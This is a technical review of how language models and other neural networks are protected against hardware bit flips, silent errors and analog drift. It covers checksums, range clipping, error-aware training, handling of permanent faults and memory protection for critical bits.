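The classical tolerance is K×u, where K is the number of products in each sum and u is the relative size of a rounding error. Its derivation holds only if K×u is at most 0.01. For a K of 4,096, Khosla cites K×u values of about 0.0005 for float32, 4 for float16 and 32 for bfloat16, so the formula is not valid for the two 16-bit formats in which most language models run.

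Khosla therefore measured the rounding error directly. He ran 20,000 error-free bfloat16 multiplications of 4,096×4,096 matrices and compared the two sums for every row, about 80 million comparisons in all. From these he extrapolated a threshold that should give one false alarm per million multiplications. He then flipped single bits in the product and counted how many the check caught:

| Bit flipped in a bfloat16 output | Share caught |
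|---|---|
| Upper half of the exponent | 83% |
| Lower half of the exponent | 69% |
| Sign | 78% |
| Upper four bits of the fraction | 5% |
| Lowest three bits of the fraction | 0% |

Overall, the check caught 76% of single exponent flips, short of the 90% target that Khosla had set in advance.

The size of the threshold explains most of these results. For Khosla's random matrices, the threshold is a difference of about 13 in a row's sum, while a typical entry of the product is about 21 in size. A sign flip changes an entry by twice its size, so it goes undetected if the entry is smaller than about 6.5. A flip in the lowest fraction bits changes an entry by at most about 3%, or 0.6 for a typical entry, which can't be distinguished from rounding error. Even a flip in the top exponent bit can go undetected if it shrinks the entry almost to zero, because the sum then changes by no more than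 the entry's size.

A threshold about 15% lower would have caught 80% of exponent flips but raised more false alarms. The chosen threshold may already raise more false alarms than Khosla intended, because the largest difference in an earlier test of 2,000 error-free multiplications exceeded it. At a rate of one false alarm per million multiplications, only about 0.2% of such tests would contain a false alarm.

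Even at one false alarm per million checks, a language model with 32 blocks and seven checked multiplications per block would raise a false alarm about every 4,500 decoding steps, because each step involves 224 checks. This is tolerable if the system only repeats one multiplication, but not if it takes the GPU out of service. Gao and colleagues report no false alarms in 100,000 trials for each setting. At 95% confidence, that result is still consistent with a rate of up to about 3 per 100,000, or one false alarm every 150 steps in the same model.

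V-ABFT calculates a new tolerance for each multiplication from the average, largest and smallest values in each row of the inputs. The tolerance therefore adapts to the data, whereas Khosla's threshold applies to one GPU and one kind of random matrix. In bfloat16, V-ABFT's tolerance was 48 to 158 times the actual rounding difference, compared with 300 to 4,233 times for an earlier adaptive method. V-ABFT caught at least 99.8% of flips in each of the top five exponent bits when the matrices were fairly small, but at most 20% in the lowest exponent bit.

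Checking shorter rows makes the test more sensitive, because each sum collects fewer rounding errors. For one of the lower exponent bits, V-ABFT's detection rate fell from 40% with 256 columns to zero with 4,096. Checking the result before the chip rounds it to 16 bits also helps. Gao and colleagues estimate that this makes the check about 1,000 times finer. However, it requires changing the GPU's multiplication program and misses errors during the final rounding or storage.

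A check for whether the difference is larger than the threshold also needs to handle NaN (not a number). Any such comparison with NaN is false, so the NaN passes the check. Khosla's first analysis contained this kind of mistake and understated detection by up to 14 percentage points in some tests.

High detection rates for injected exponent flips don't guarantee that a checksum will expose a real faulty GPU. Khosla reports that Ma and colleagues tried a float32 checksum on 15 machines with known silent errors, and it flagged only one. They attribute the misses to errors small enough to pass as rounding. Some of the machines may also have made no errors in the operations tested, since six of the 15 gave no wrong results in the forward pass in another experiment by the same team.

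### Cheaper checks and harmless errors

Altenbernd and colleagues tested a simpler check for language-model inference. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality sets an upper limit on every entry of a matrix product:

size of an entry ≤ length of its row in A × length of its column in W

The length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example above, the longest row of A is (3, 4), with a length of 5, and the longest column of W is (6, 8), with a length of 10. No entry of AW can exceed the product of these lengths, which is 50. This check would catch the corrupted value of 58, but it would miss a bit flip that turned the 19 into 27, because 27 is within the limit. The checksum would catch both errors.

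Despite this weakness, the limit caught 99% as many faults as V-ABFT in four ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and it cut the overhead of checking by 87%. The tests used 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 reading questions, and neither method raised a false alarm in the fault-free runs. The methods caught similar numbers of faults because V-ABFT's tolerance is also loose in bfloat16, so both mostly caught large exponent errors and missed small ones. The saving in overhead shrank when the server processed 64 requests at once, as expected from the 1/m overhead of a column checksum.

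For the router in a mixture-of-experts model, the limit caught only 55% as many faults as V-ABFT. A router chooses experts by comparing scores, so a small error can change the choice while staying far below the limit. Checksums work better there, and they should add little overall overhead because the router is a small part of the model.

Both methods check one multiplication at a time, so an error too small to trigger the check can still spread through the key-value cache. When Altenbernd and colleagues switched off the cache and recalculated everything at each step, fewer faults changed the output. Running a model without the cache would be far too slow for normal use, however.

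*ReaLM* deliberately ignores some of the errors that its checksums find. It is a design for an accelerator that multiplies 8-bit integers, so its checksums are exact and need no tolerance for rounding. The design lowers the voltage to save energy, which causes occasional arithmetic errors. An ordinary checksum system would waste the energy saved by repeating every calculation that contained an error.

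The designers injected errors of different sizes and numbers into each part of a model. Most parts tolerated a few large errors or many tiny ones, but not a moderate number of medium-sized ones. The parts that feed a normalisation layer tolerated only small errors. ReaLM therefore does the following for each multiplication:

1. It compares the expected and actual sum of each column.
2. It adds up the differences and uses the total to set a size below which errors count as harmless.
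3. It counts the columns whose differences exceed that size.
4. If the count is above a limit fitted to that part of the model, it repeats the multiplication at normal voltage.

One test lowered the voltage from 0.9 to 0.72 volts for the multiplication that produces the keys in OPT-1.3B. Without protection, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 18.54. With ReaLM it rose by 0.29, and the chip used 23% less energy than with earlier methods. The extra circuits increased area by 1.42% and power by 1.79%. The designers had set the limits to allow perplexity to rise by 0.3, so the small rise mainly confirms that the tuning worked.

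The savings reached 36% for the multiplication that produces the values in attention, but only about 3% for the two layers that feed normalisation. All these figures come from simulations of a chip design. The limits are based on average performance, so an error that ReaLM ignores could still spoil a particular answer. The limits would also need refitting for a floating-point GPU, where a single wrong value can be far larger than in an integer design.

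### Keeping activations within their normal range

Range restriction checks whether the result of a calculation is plausible, not whether it is correct. Before deployment, engineers run the model on ordinary inputs and record the smallest and largest activations in each layer. During inference, the software replaces any activation outside this range with zero or the nearest limit. Ranger, which Chen, Li and Pattabiraman published in 2021, applied range restriction to the outputs of activation functions, mainly in image networks, and added almost no running time.

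In *FT2*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found two obstacles to using such methods in language models. First, recording the ranges took between 4.7 and 217.5 hours on an A100 GPU. Second, the ranges depend on the text. When the team used ranges recorded on a different kind of text, clipping made between 1.1% and 1.8% of correct answers wrong, even without a hardware fault.

Clipping that spoils even a small share of normal answers can do more harm than good, because real requests rarely have a fault. In runs with a single-bit fault, an unprotected model gave a wrong answer about 1–3% of the time. If one request in a million has such a fault, perfect protection would prevent at most 3 wrong answers per 100 million requests, while clipping that spoils 1% of normal answers would spoil about a million.

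FT2 avoids the separate recording stage by learning the ranges afresh for each request. It works as follows:

1. While the model reads the prompt and produces the first token, FT2 records the smallest and largest activations in each protected layer. At this stage it corrects only NaNs.
2. It doubles these limits, because one pass gives too small a sample. Without this step, clipping damaged so many normal values that the model made more mistakes than with no protection.
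3. For every later token, it replaces NaNs with zero and moves any value outside the range to the nearest limit.

FT2 protects only the layers whose output reaches the next matrix multiplication without first passing through an activation function or the scaling step in attention, since either of these can shrink a huge error. In a Llama model, the rule selects the value and output projections in attention and the up and down projections in the feed-forward block. The team tested the rule on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, by removing protection from one layer at a time. The rate of wrong answers stayed below 0.4% when the unprotected layer was one the rule leaves out, but rose to between 0.75% and 1.82% when it was one the rule selects.

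The main experiments covered seven models with between 1.5 and 7.6 billion weights, two sets of reading questions and one set of mathematics problems. Each run had one fault: a single bit flip, a double bit flip or a bit flip in the exponent. The team counted an answer as wrong only if it no longer contained the correct information. On average, FT2 reduced the rate of wrong answers by 92.92%, to 0.25%, and added 3.42% to the running time, with a maximum of 8.91%. With ranges recorded in advance instead, the rate was slightly lower, at 0.20%.

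Ranger left the rate at 2.83% because it protects none of the matrix multiplications directly. MaxiMals, a later method, left it at 0.81%. Sun, Zhu and colleagues had to rebuild the rival methods themselves, so their figures for those methods are less certain.

### Large activations and errors that stay in range

Even without faults, some activations in a language model are far larger than the rest, and the model's output depends on them. Setting such a value to zero can do more harm than the fault would have done. FT2 therefore sets outliers to the limit instead, so a legitimate value slightly above it changes only a little.

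The drawback is that a corrupted value also stays large. Suppose the largest activation during the first token is 10, so the limit is 20, and a bit flip turns 0.5 into 32,768. FT2 reduces it to 20, which is still 40 times the correct value. Even so, this prevents most of the damage. If the other 2,047 numbers in the row all have a size of 1, the next normalisation shrinks them by only about 9%. A layer with legitimate activations of 2,000 gets much weaker protection, because its limit is 4,000 and a corrupted value of 3,000 passes unchanged.

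Errors inside the range always pass, including sign flips, fraction flips and large values that shrink to nearly zero. Sun, Zhu and colleagues argue that small errors rarely change an answer, and their low rate of wrong answers supports this for a single error. That rate is weaker evidence when a defective circuit produces many plausible errors in one answer, because their tests never injected more than one fault per request.

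A persistent fault would also undermine how FT2 learns its ranges. If a defective multiplier or a wrong weight produces huge values during the first token, FT2 records them as normal and accepts similar values later. The FT2 paper considers two faults in the same layer during one request extremely unlikely. That assumption is reasonable for particle strikes but not for defective GPUs, which can repeat the same error.

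Another weakness of FT2 is that it barely protects the first token, which in multiple-choice tests is the answer. Sun, Zhu and colleagues point out that generating this token took less than 9% of the running time, and that faults at this stage caused wrong answers in fewer than 0.5% of runs once NaNs were removed. But in their tasks the first token was often an unimportant word such as "the".

### Protecting the most sensitive steps

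Huang and colleagues propose four software protections based on where their injected faults did the most harm.

The first method applies checksums only to layers that compress a list of activations or keep it the same length. In Phi-3.5-mini, these are the final layer of attention and the compressing layer in each block. Coverage, which Huang and colleagues define as the share of the accuracy loss that the protection prevents, ranged from 80.04% for Python problems on Gemma to 90.31% for school mathematics on Phi. The method needs only 31–32% of the arithmetic operations that full checksums need, but this figure leaves out the time spent moving data.

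The choice of layers has independent support. ReaLM found the same two to be the most sensitive, and FT2's rule also selects both. The studies disagree about the expanding layers. Huang and colleagues found them to be the most resilient, but FT2 protects one of the two and attributes MaxiMals' poor results on Llama and Qwen models to leaving that layer unprotected. Phi merges the two expanding layers into one, so a test of the merged layer may hide a difference between them.

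The second proposal is to generate the first token twice. After reading the prompt, the model processes its last token again, using the same key-value cache, and compares the two results. If they differ, it discards the work and starts again. This caught 82.20% of the accuracy-reducing faults injected while the model read the prompt or calculated the first token, and it increased the time to the first token by 3.37%. Because the 82.20% covers only harmful faults, it isn't directly comparable with the figure for selective checksums.

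Most of the missed faults had damaged the cache, which both calculations then used. A wrong weight could go undetected for the same reason. The method protects only the first token, so it suits multiple-choice questions better than long answers. If the model picks its tokens at random, both calculations must use the same random choice, or the method will raise false alarms on healthy hardware.

The third proposal, mixed precision, runs the compressing layers with 8-bit integers and the rest of the model in float16. Integers tolerate bit flips better, but their lower precision costs some accuracy even without faults:

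| Phi-3.5-mini | Science questions, no fault | Science questions, one fault | Yes-or-no questions, no fault | Yes-or-no questions, one fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All float16 | 85.20% | 81.76% | 84.00% | 79.35% |
| Mixed precision | 84.39% | 83.01% | 82.93% | 81.74% |

On the science questions, mixed precision scores 0.81 points lower on normal requests and 1.25 points higher on faulty ones, so it would improve the average only if at least 39% of requests had a fault. On the yes-or-no questions, the threshold is 31%. No usable server has fault rates this high, so the added resilience is worth having only where an operator already uses integers to save memory or time.

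The fourth method is to put more worked examples in the prompt. When faults occurred during the first token, Phi's accuracy on science questions rose from 78.46% with no examples to 81.76% with ten, while its accuracy without faults changed little. The examples make every prompt longer, and too many can reduce accuracy. Huang and colleagues leave open how many to use. This method also doesn't detect faults, so a defective GPU would stay in service.

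A more recent method, RetryTrigger, checks for signs of corruption in how the model generates tokens and repeats part of the work when it finds them. It needs no hardware changes and could in principle protect the whole answer, including the later tokens that Huang and colleagues' second method does not cover. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports that RetryTrigger suppressed up to 95.33% of silent errors with an average overhead of 4.12%. Because the first figure is a maximum and the second is an average, they may not describe the same test.

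## Can a network be trained to tolerate bit errors?

Networks can be trained to tolerate bit errors, within limits. Researchers have trained small image classifiers that still work when about 1% of the bits in their weights are wrong, and they have retrained networks to run on chips with thousands of broken multipliers. The evidence for language models is much weaker, and protecting their few most dangerous bits may achieve more than training.

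### Why engineers accept bit errors

A memory circuit's switching power varies with the square of its supply voltage, so lowering the voltage by 10% saves about 19%. Below a certain voltage the weakest cells begin to fail, and the error rate rises exponentially as the voltage drops further. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2020) uses measurements from 32 small arrays of on-chip memory, where accepting 1% wrong bits reduced the energy per access by about 30% compared with the lowest error-free voltage.

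Main memory (DRAM) offers further savings. It stores each bit as an electrical charge that leaks away, so the memory controller has to refresh every cell regularly. Refreshing less often saves energy, but some cells then lose their bit. The controller can also read a row of cells sooner after opening it, which saves time but misreads the slowest cells. In *EDEN*, Koppula, Orosa and colleagues (2019) cite estimates that DRAM uses 30–80% of the energy in systems built around AI accelerators.

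Ordinary error correction doesn't work at such high error rates. When 1% of bits are wrong, 13.5% of 64-bit words contain two or more errors, and the error-correcting code usually used in servers can correct only one error per word.

### The training objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples. Error-aware training minimises the average over both the examples and the possible hardware errors. Stutz and colleagues use this objective:

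minimise over w the average of L(f(x; w), y) + L(f(x; w̃), y)

Here x is an input, y is the correct answer, f is the network and L is the loss. The clean weights are w, and w̃ is a copy in which each stored bit has flipped with probability p. The clean term keeps training stable and limits the drop in accuracy on fault-free hardware. Training for analog chips uses small random noise instead of bit flips.

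Nobody could average over every possible error pattern, so the algorithm draws a new one at each step:

1. It clips every weight to a range such as −0.1 to 0.1.
2. It quantises the weights to the integers that the chip would store.
3. It makes a copy of these integers and flips each bit with probability p.
4. It converts both sets of integers back to ordinary numbers, runs the same examples through both networks and calculates both losses.
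5. It adds the two gradients, which show how each loss changes with the weights, and uses the sum to update the clean, full-precision weights.

Suppose a weight is 0.03 and the clipping limit is 0.1. With 8-bit integers, one step is 0.1/127, or about 0.0008, so the chip stores the weight as 38, which is 00100110 in binary. Flipping the second bit from the left gives 102, and the weight becomes 0.08. The algorithm calculates the second loss with 0.08 but applies the update to 0.03, so the flip affects the weight only through the update.

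Stutz and colleagues found that flipping bits from the start of training could prevent the network from learning at all, so they began only after the loss without bit errors had fallen below a set value. The second pass, with flipped bits, roughly doubles the computation per training step, but the finished model runs at its normal speed.

### Early results on low-power memory

Koppula and colleagues retrained existing networks. They raised the error rate in stages, every two passes through the training data, because starting at the full rate sometimes destroyed the network's accuracy. On a real memory module, LeNet, a small image classifier, kept its normal accuracy when they lowered the module's voltage by about 0.25 volts from 1.35, and when they cut the wait before reading a row from 12.5 to 8 nanoseconds.

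Simulations of larger image networks used error patterns fitted to real modules. The highest error rate that kept accuracy within 1% of normal ranged from 0.5% of bits for SqueezeNet to 5% for VGG-16. DRAM energy use fell by an average of 21% on a simulated CPU, 37% on a GPU, and 31% and 32% on two accelerators. If DRAM uses 30–80% of an accelerator system's energy, the whole system would use about 9–26% less.

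Retraining accounted for only a small part of this tolerance. Koppula and colleagues also added a run-time check that replaces implausibly large numbers with zero. In networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers, the check raised the tolerable error rate by a factor of 10,000, from one bit in 10 million to one in 1,000. Retraining raised it by a factor of 5 to 10. In these networks, replacing the large numbers with zero worked better than replacing them with the nearest normal value, which is what FT2 does for language models.

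Stutz and colleagues trained a network with 5.5 million weights to sort small images into ten classes. These are the percentages of images that the 8-bit version misclassified, averaged over 50 random error patterns:

| Training method | No wrong bits | 0.5% wrong | 1% wrong | 1.5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved quantisation | 4.32 | 11.28 | 32.05 | 68.65 |
| The same, with weight clipping | 4.82 | 6.95 | 8.93 | 12.22 |
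| The same, with clipping and bit flips | 4.90 | 6.36 | 7.41 | 8.65 |

The improved quantisation differs from the standard version in details such as rounding to the nearest integer instead of discarding the remainder. With standard quantisation, the network misclassified 24.76% of images when 0.5% of bits were wrong, more than twice as many as with the improved version. In a 4-bit network with clipped weights, rounding alone reduced the share of images misclassified from 90.36%, which is no better than guessing, to 7.71%.

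Overall, the methods saved about 20% of the energy while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. A 4-bit version saved 30% and lowered accuracy by less than 2.5 points. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the study, reduced the accuracy loss at the 30% saving to 2 points and extended the training to errors in activations and inputs. The savings are calculated from the measured energy per memory access, so a whole chip would save a smaller share.

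### Why clipping the weights helps

Clipping accounted for most of the improvement in these tests. With 1% of bits wrong, it reduced misclassification from 32.05% to 8.93%, and training with bit flips removed only another 1.5 percentage points. A tighter limit of 0.05 reduced misclassification to 7.18% without any bit flips in training, though misclassification on error-free memory rose to 5.44%.

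Shrinking every weight by the same factor shrinks the correct values as much as the errors, and it usually leaves the network's decisions unchanged. The smaller errors that come with smaller weights therefore don't alone explain why clipping helps.

Stutz and colleagues attribute the benefit of clipping to its interaction with the loss. The usual loss for classifiers rewards confident answers, which require large differences between the final scores. A network with clipped weights can't produce these differences with a few large weights, so it has to use many smaller ones. For example, an output of 1 could come from one connection that contributes 1, or from ten that contribute 0.1 each. Losing one connection removes the whole output in the first case but only a tenth of it in the second.

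They tested this explanation by training the network with a target confidence of 90% instead of 100%. The lower target should reduce the need to spread the computation across many weights, making the network more vulnerable to bit errors. With a clipping limit of 0.15 and 1% of bits wrong, the misclassification rate rose from 13.08% to 29.40%.

### Training for one chip's errors

Low-voltage errors tend to recur in the same cells of a memory array, and a cell that fails at one voltage usually fails at lower voltages too. The weak cells differ between arrays, but an engineer could measure one chip's faulty cells and train a network to tolerate that exact pattern.

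Stutz and colleagues found that training a network on a fixed pattern of bit errors helps only under the conditions used in training. Their network was trained on a pattern with 2.5% of bits wrong, and it misclassified 7.87% of images with that pattern. At a simulated higher voltage, only 1% of bits were wrong, all of them also wrong during training, yet misclassification rose to 14.14%. The network had probably learned to compensate for particular flips, and the compensation caused errors once those flips were gone. Clipping reduced this effect, but on new random patterns with 2.5% of bits wrong, even the clipped network misclassified 61.59% of images.

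Training on a new random pattern at each step avoids most of this problem. Stutz and colleagues tested a network trained this way on error patterns measured from two real chips. It misclassified 9.37% of images on one chip with 2.75% of bits wrong, and 9.00% on the other with only 1.08% wrong. The second chip was harder because its errors lined up in columns, and a bad column can affect the top bit of many weights at once. Two chips are a small sample, but the results show the layout of errors matters as well as their number.

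Koppula and colleagues also found that the benefit of retraining depends on how well the assumed error pattern fits the real one. Retraining ResNet101, a larger image classifier, with a poorly fitting error model barely helped, while a well-fitting model raised the tolerable error rate more than tenfold. Errors in their memory modules remained stable for days if the temperature stayed within 5 °C, but larger temperature changes and ageing would require new measurements.

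### Working around permanent faults

Some chips have multipliers that are permanently broken. In *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018) simulated an accelerator modelled on Google's TPU, with a 256 × 256 grid of multipliers. With four of them broken, a speech-recognition network's accuracy fell from 74.13% to 39.69%.

Each multiplier in this design holds a weight while the activations pass through. The chip cuts a large weight matrix into blocks of 256 × 256 and loads them one after another, so the weight for output i and input j always goes to the multiplier in

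column i mod 256, row j mod 256

where "mod" means the remainder after division. Factory tests show which multipliers are broken, and this rule then gives the affected weights. In a layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs, one broken multiplier affects about 61 of the 4 million weights.

Zhang and colleagues set these weights to zero and retrain the others, resetting the affected weights after every update. The chip also needs a bypass around each multiplier, because a broken one might not return zero even when its weight is zero. The bypasses add about 9% to the area, and designers must include them before manufacture.

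The speech network and a handwritten-digit network lost almost no accuracy without retraining when a quarter of the multipliers were broken, and retraining kept their accuracy close to normal with half broken. AlexNet, an image classifier, was 8% less accurate with half the multipliers broken, even after retraining. Retraining AlexNet took up to an hour per chip, though 12 minutes gave only slightly lower accuracy when a quarter of the multipliers were broken.

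Each chip has its own faults, so each needs its own version of the network. At 12 minutes per chip, retraining for 1,000 chips would take 200 hours, and a much larger network would take far longer. *eFAT* (2023) calculates how much retraining each chip needs and, where that is worthwhile, combines the fault maps of several chips so that they can share the retraining. *Reduce* (2023) describes another method, which rearranges the weights so that the least important ones fall on broken multipliers.

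*Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (Ait Alama, Sakpal and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to keep using an accelerator with some faults in which a single bit is stuck at 0 or 1. If an exponent bit is stuck at 0, the software can scale the numbers so that this bit should be 0, then reverse the scaling afterwards. If a sign bit in a weight register is stuck, it can rearrange the matrix. For faults in the highest fraction bits, it fine-tunes the network with the fault included. These methods need no new hardware and brought image networks close to their normal accuracy, but increased running time by 17.8% on average.

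All these methods need the fault to be known and stable, and many of the faults in ByteDance's GPUs are not. A GPU also assigns work to its circuits as they become free, so it does not always use the same multiplier for a given weight.

### Fine-tuning language models

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, fine-tune existing language models with a method called FlipGuard. In each pass through the training data, FlipGuard selects a share of the weights and flips one random bit in each. It then minimises

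task loss + λ × distance between the clean and corrupted models' outputs

where λ sets the importance of the second term. Whereas Stutz and colleagues train the corrupted network to give the right answer, FlipGuard trains it to give the same answer as the clean one.

FlipGuard also keeps the top exponent bit of every weight at 0. This affects few weights, because only 1,445 of GPT-2's 124 million are large enough to need that bit. During fine-tuning, FlipGuard clips the weights to keep them below 2. A later hardware fault can still flip the bit, so the model must also reset it to 0 during inference.

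These are some of the results when 1% of the weights had a flipped bit:

| Model and test | No errors | Errors | Errors, with FlipGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, judging sentiment | 93.18% | 76.12% | 85.39% |
| Gemma 2, detecting paraphrases | 88.68% | 69.38% | 73.88% |
| Llama 3.2, school mathematics | 44.41% | 32.35% | 38.84% |
| GPT-2, perplexity (lower is better) | 40.45 | 92.64 | 56.29 |

Across all 18 combinations of model and test, FlipGuard recovered 23% to 70% of the loss, typically about half. The largest model had 3 billion weights. On GPT-2, with a method that trains only a small set of added weights, FlipGuard took 22% more computing time than normal fine-tuning.

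These figures may come from milder errors than Chen and colleagues describe. One per cent of GPT-2's weights is 1.24 million, so if the weights are 32-bit numbers, about 39,000 of the flips should hit the top exponent bit. *RangeGuard* found that one unlucky exponent flip could break a Llama 3.2 model, yet GPT-2's accuracy at judging sentiment fell only from 92.73% to 75.61%.

Chen and colleagues' comparison with ordinary error-correcting memory is also hard to explain. If each affected weight has one flipped bit and each memory word holds two 32-bit weights, the usual code should repair all but about 1% of the wrong weights, leaving errors in about 0.01% of GPT-2's weights. Yet they report that GPT-2 scored only 76.52% with the code, compared with 81.31% when it had no protection and errors in ten times as many weights. The results are therefore weak evidence that FlipGuard works better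 than ordinary error correction.

*Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) trains language models to tolerate errors that the hardware has already detected. It assumes that an arithmetic circuit discards its last four additions when it detects an error. The training simulates this by setting blocks of four numbers to zero, with a probability of up to 20% per block, and chooses new blocks for every piece of text. The network therefore has to tolerate missing numbers but not extremely large ones. The simulation leaves normalisation and the final output layer free of faults, so these parts would still need other protection.

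### Protecting only the important bits

Other recent methods leave training unchanged and alter only how the hardware stores the model's numbers. They rely on the fact that errors in some bit positions do much more harm than errors in others. In the tests for *RangeGuard*, errors in the sign and fraction bits had little effect until about one bit in 100,000 was wrong.

*Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (2025) groups bits by position, so the top bits of many numbers are stored together, then the second bits, and so on. The memory controller can then apply a strong code to only the critical groups. In bfloat16, protecting the sign and exponent would cover 9 of the 16 bits.

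*Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier* (Xie, Ul Haq and colleagues, 2025) proposes cheaper memory chips without built-in error correction. The memory controller repairs the errors instead and can give important data more protection. With one raw bit in 1,000 wrong, the system kept 78% of its normal throughput, and language models kept at least 97% of their normal accuracy on a common-sense test and 94% on a knowledge test.

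*SHIELD* (2026) saves refresh energy in the on-chip memory that holds activations. It keeps the sign and exponent bits in reliable memory and stops refreshing the fraction bits of activations needed for at most 1.5 milliseconds. Output quality stayed stable even with 25% of these fraction bits wrong. The key-value cache has to last longer, so SHIELD still refreshes its fraction bits, but less often.

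### Training or run-time protection

Error-aware training adds no work during inference, but it has drawbacks. *ESupNNet* (2026), which proposes a separate network to detect errors, points out that such training can reduce fault-free accuracy and uses a lot of energy. Retraining also changes the model's weights, so an operator would have to retest a model that had already passed its tests.

As with mixed precision, the loss of accuracy applies to every request. In Stutz and colleagues' main test, training with both clipping and bit flips raised misclassification by 0.58 points on error-free memory and lowered it by 24.64 points when 1% of bits were wrong. This training would reduce misclassification overall only if at least 2.3% of requests ran on memory with that error rate. A low-voltage chip can meet this condition all the time, but a normal server with error-correcting memory almost never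 would.

The error rate assumed in training also limits the benefit. The network that Stutz and colleagues trained with 1% of bits wrong misclassified 7.41% of images at that rate and 8.65% at 1.5%. Its accuracy fell gradually, but its designers still had to choose a rate in advance. Unlike a checksum or an error-correcting code, this training gives the operator no warning that a chip is failing.

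Run-time protection can also save energy, without retraining. *ReaLM* saves up to 36%, similar to the memory energy saved by error-aware training on small image networks, though the figures cover different parts of the hardware. The two approaches can also be combined, as in EDEN, where a run-time check removes very large errors and retraining helps the network tolerate smaller ones.

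## How do analog chips drift and vary, and what does this do to a network?

An analog chip stores almost every weight with a slight error, and the errors usually grow over time. Networks tolerate small errors fairly well when they vary independently from one memory cell to the next, but a change shared by all the cells can be far more damaging. On one real chip, a drop of about 20% in average conductance reduced an image classifier's accuracy to chance level.

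### How a crossbar multiplies

The grid of memory cells in such a chip is called a crossbar. The inputs are voltages on its rows, and the outputs are currents from its columns. If V_i is the voltage on row i and G_ij is the conductance of the cell where row i meets column j, the current from column j is

I_j = G_1j·V_1 + G_2j·V_2 + … + G_nj·V_n

A conductance can't be negative, so many chips store each weight in a pair of cells and subtract one current from the other. The weight is proportional to the difference between the two conductances, G⁺ − G⁻. The largest weight in a layer gets the highest conductance the cells can reliably hold, and the other weights scale in proportion.

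Suppose this maximum is 25 microsiemens (µS, a unit of conductance) and the largest weight is 0.5. The chip stores a weight of 0.5 as 25 µS in its positive cell and a weight of −0.25 as 12.5 µS in its negative cell. The other cell in each pair stays near zero. With inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts, the two currents are 5 and 1.25 microamperes, and their difference is 3.75 microamperes. One unit of weight corresponds to 50 µS, so the chip divides 3.75 by 50 and gets 0.075, which equals 0.5×0.2 − 0.25×0.1.

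Converters connect the grid to the digital parts of the chip. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns each input into a voltage or, in many designs, a pulse whose length represents the number. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) measures the current from each column. A large weight matrix needs several crossbars, and digital circuits add their partial results. The multiplications inside attention normally stay digital because both factors change with every input (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026, *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*).

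### Where the errors come from

Programming error arises when the chip writes the weights. Cells respond unpredictably to electrical pulses, so the chip applies a pulse, reads the conductance and repeats until the value is close enough to the target. Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, programmed 10,000 cells to each of 11 conductance levels. The median standard deviation was 0.94 µS, or 3.8% of the cells' maximum conductance of 25 µS.

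More pulses can reduce this error. Falcone, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator*, needed an average of 11 pulses to bring a resistive memory cell within 2% of its target and 89 to bring it within 0.2%. The stricter limit gave a spread below 0.1 µS, measured at the last programming step. Joshi and colleagues measured theirs about 25 seconds after that step, when the cells had already begun to change, so the two spreads are not directly comparable.

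Because of device variation, cells respond differently to the same pulse and drift at different rates.

Read noise makes a cell's current fluctuate even when its stored state stays the same. In the type of cell that Falcone and colleagues used, this noise was between 0.2% and 2% of the target conductance. Some of it fluctuates slowly, so two readings taken in quick succession can share part of their error.

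Drift changes the conductance after programming, in a way that depends on the type of memory.

Some cells are stuck and can't reach their target. In the study by Joshi and colleagues, programming failed on 0.9% of the cells meant to hold a nonzero value, leaving them with the wrong weights. A chip can have spare columns to replace the worst columns.

Some cells receive less than the intended voltage because voltage is lost along the wires. If 100 microamperes flow through 100 ohms of wire, the loss is 0.01 volts, or 5% of a 0.2-volt signal. The loss at one cell depends on its position and on the currents through all the other cells. *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Luquin, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) found that voltage loss was the most significant circuit error in its simulated design.

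Converters have a limited number of levels, and a 6-bit ADC has only 64 to cover its whole range. Widening the range makes the steps between levels coarser, but narrowing it cuts off large values. One extreme value can therefore make all the others less precise. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, Karfakis and Gupta found that the opening token produced an activation of 17,616 in one layer, while later tokens stayed at or below 9. Including the opening token made the DAC's range nearly four times as wide.

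These errors behave differently over time:

| Error | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Programming error, device variation and stuck cells | Fixed from one read to the next |
| Read noise | Random at each read |
| Drift | Grows with time, at a different rate in each cell |
| Voltage loss and converter rounding | Repeats for the same inputs and weights, but changes with the inputs |

Repeating a multiplication and averaging the results mainly reduces read noise. The other errors are nearly the same each time.

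### How conductance drifts

A phase-change memory cell contains a material that conducts well when it is crystalline and poorly when it is glassy. The size of the glassy region sets the conductance. After programming, this region slowly settles into a less conductive state, and the conductance follows a power law:

g(t) = g0 × (t/t0)^(−v)

Here g0 is the conductance measured at time t0 after programming, and v is the drift exponent. With v = 0.05 and t0 = 20 seconds, one day is 4,320 times t0, so after a day the cell keeps 4,320^(−0.05), or about 66%, of its conductance. The cell loses another 11% of its remaining conductance with each tenfold increase in time, whether from 20 to 200 seconds or from day 1 to day 10.

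The exponent v varies from cell to cell, so the weights don't all shrink by the same proportion. After a day, a cell with v = 0.04 keeps about 72% of its initial value, and one with v = 0.06 keeps about 61%. If the two weights began equal, the first is now about 18% larger. Multiplying both by a single correction factor can restore their average but doesn't remove this difference.

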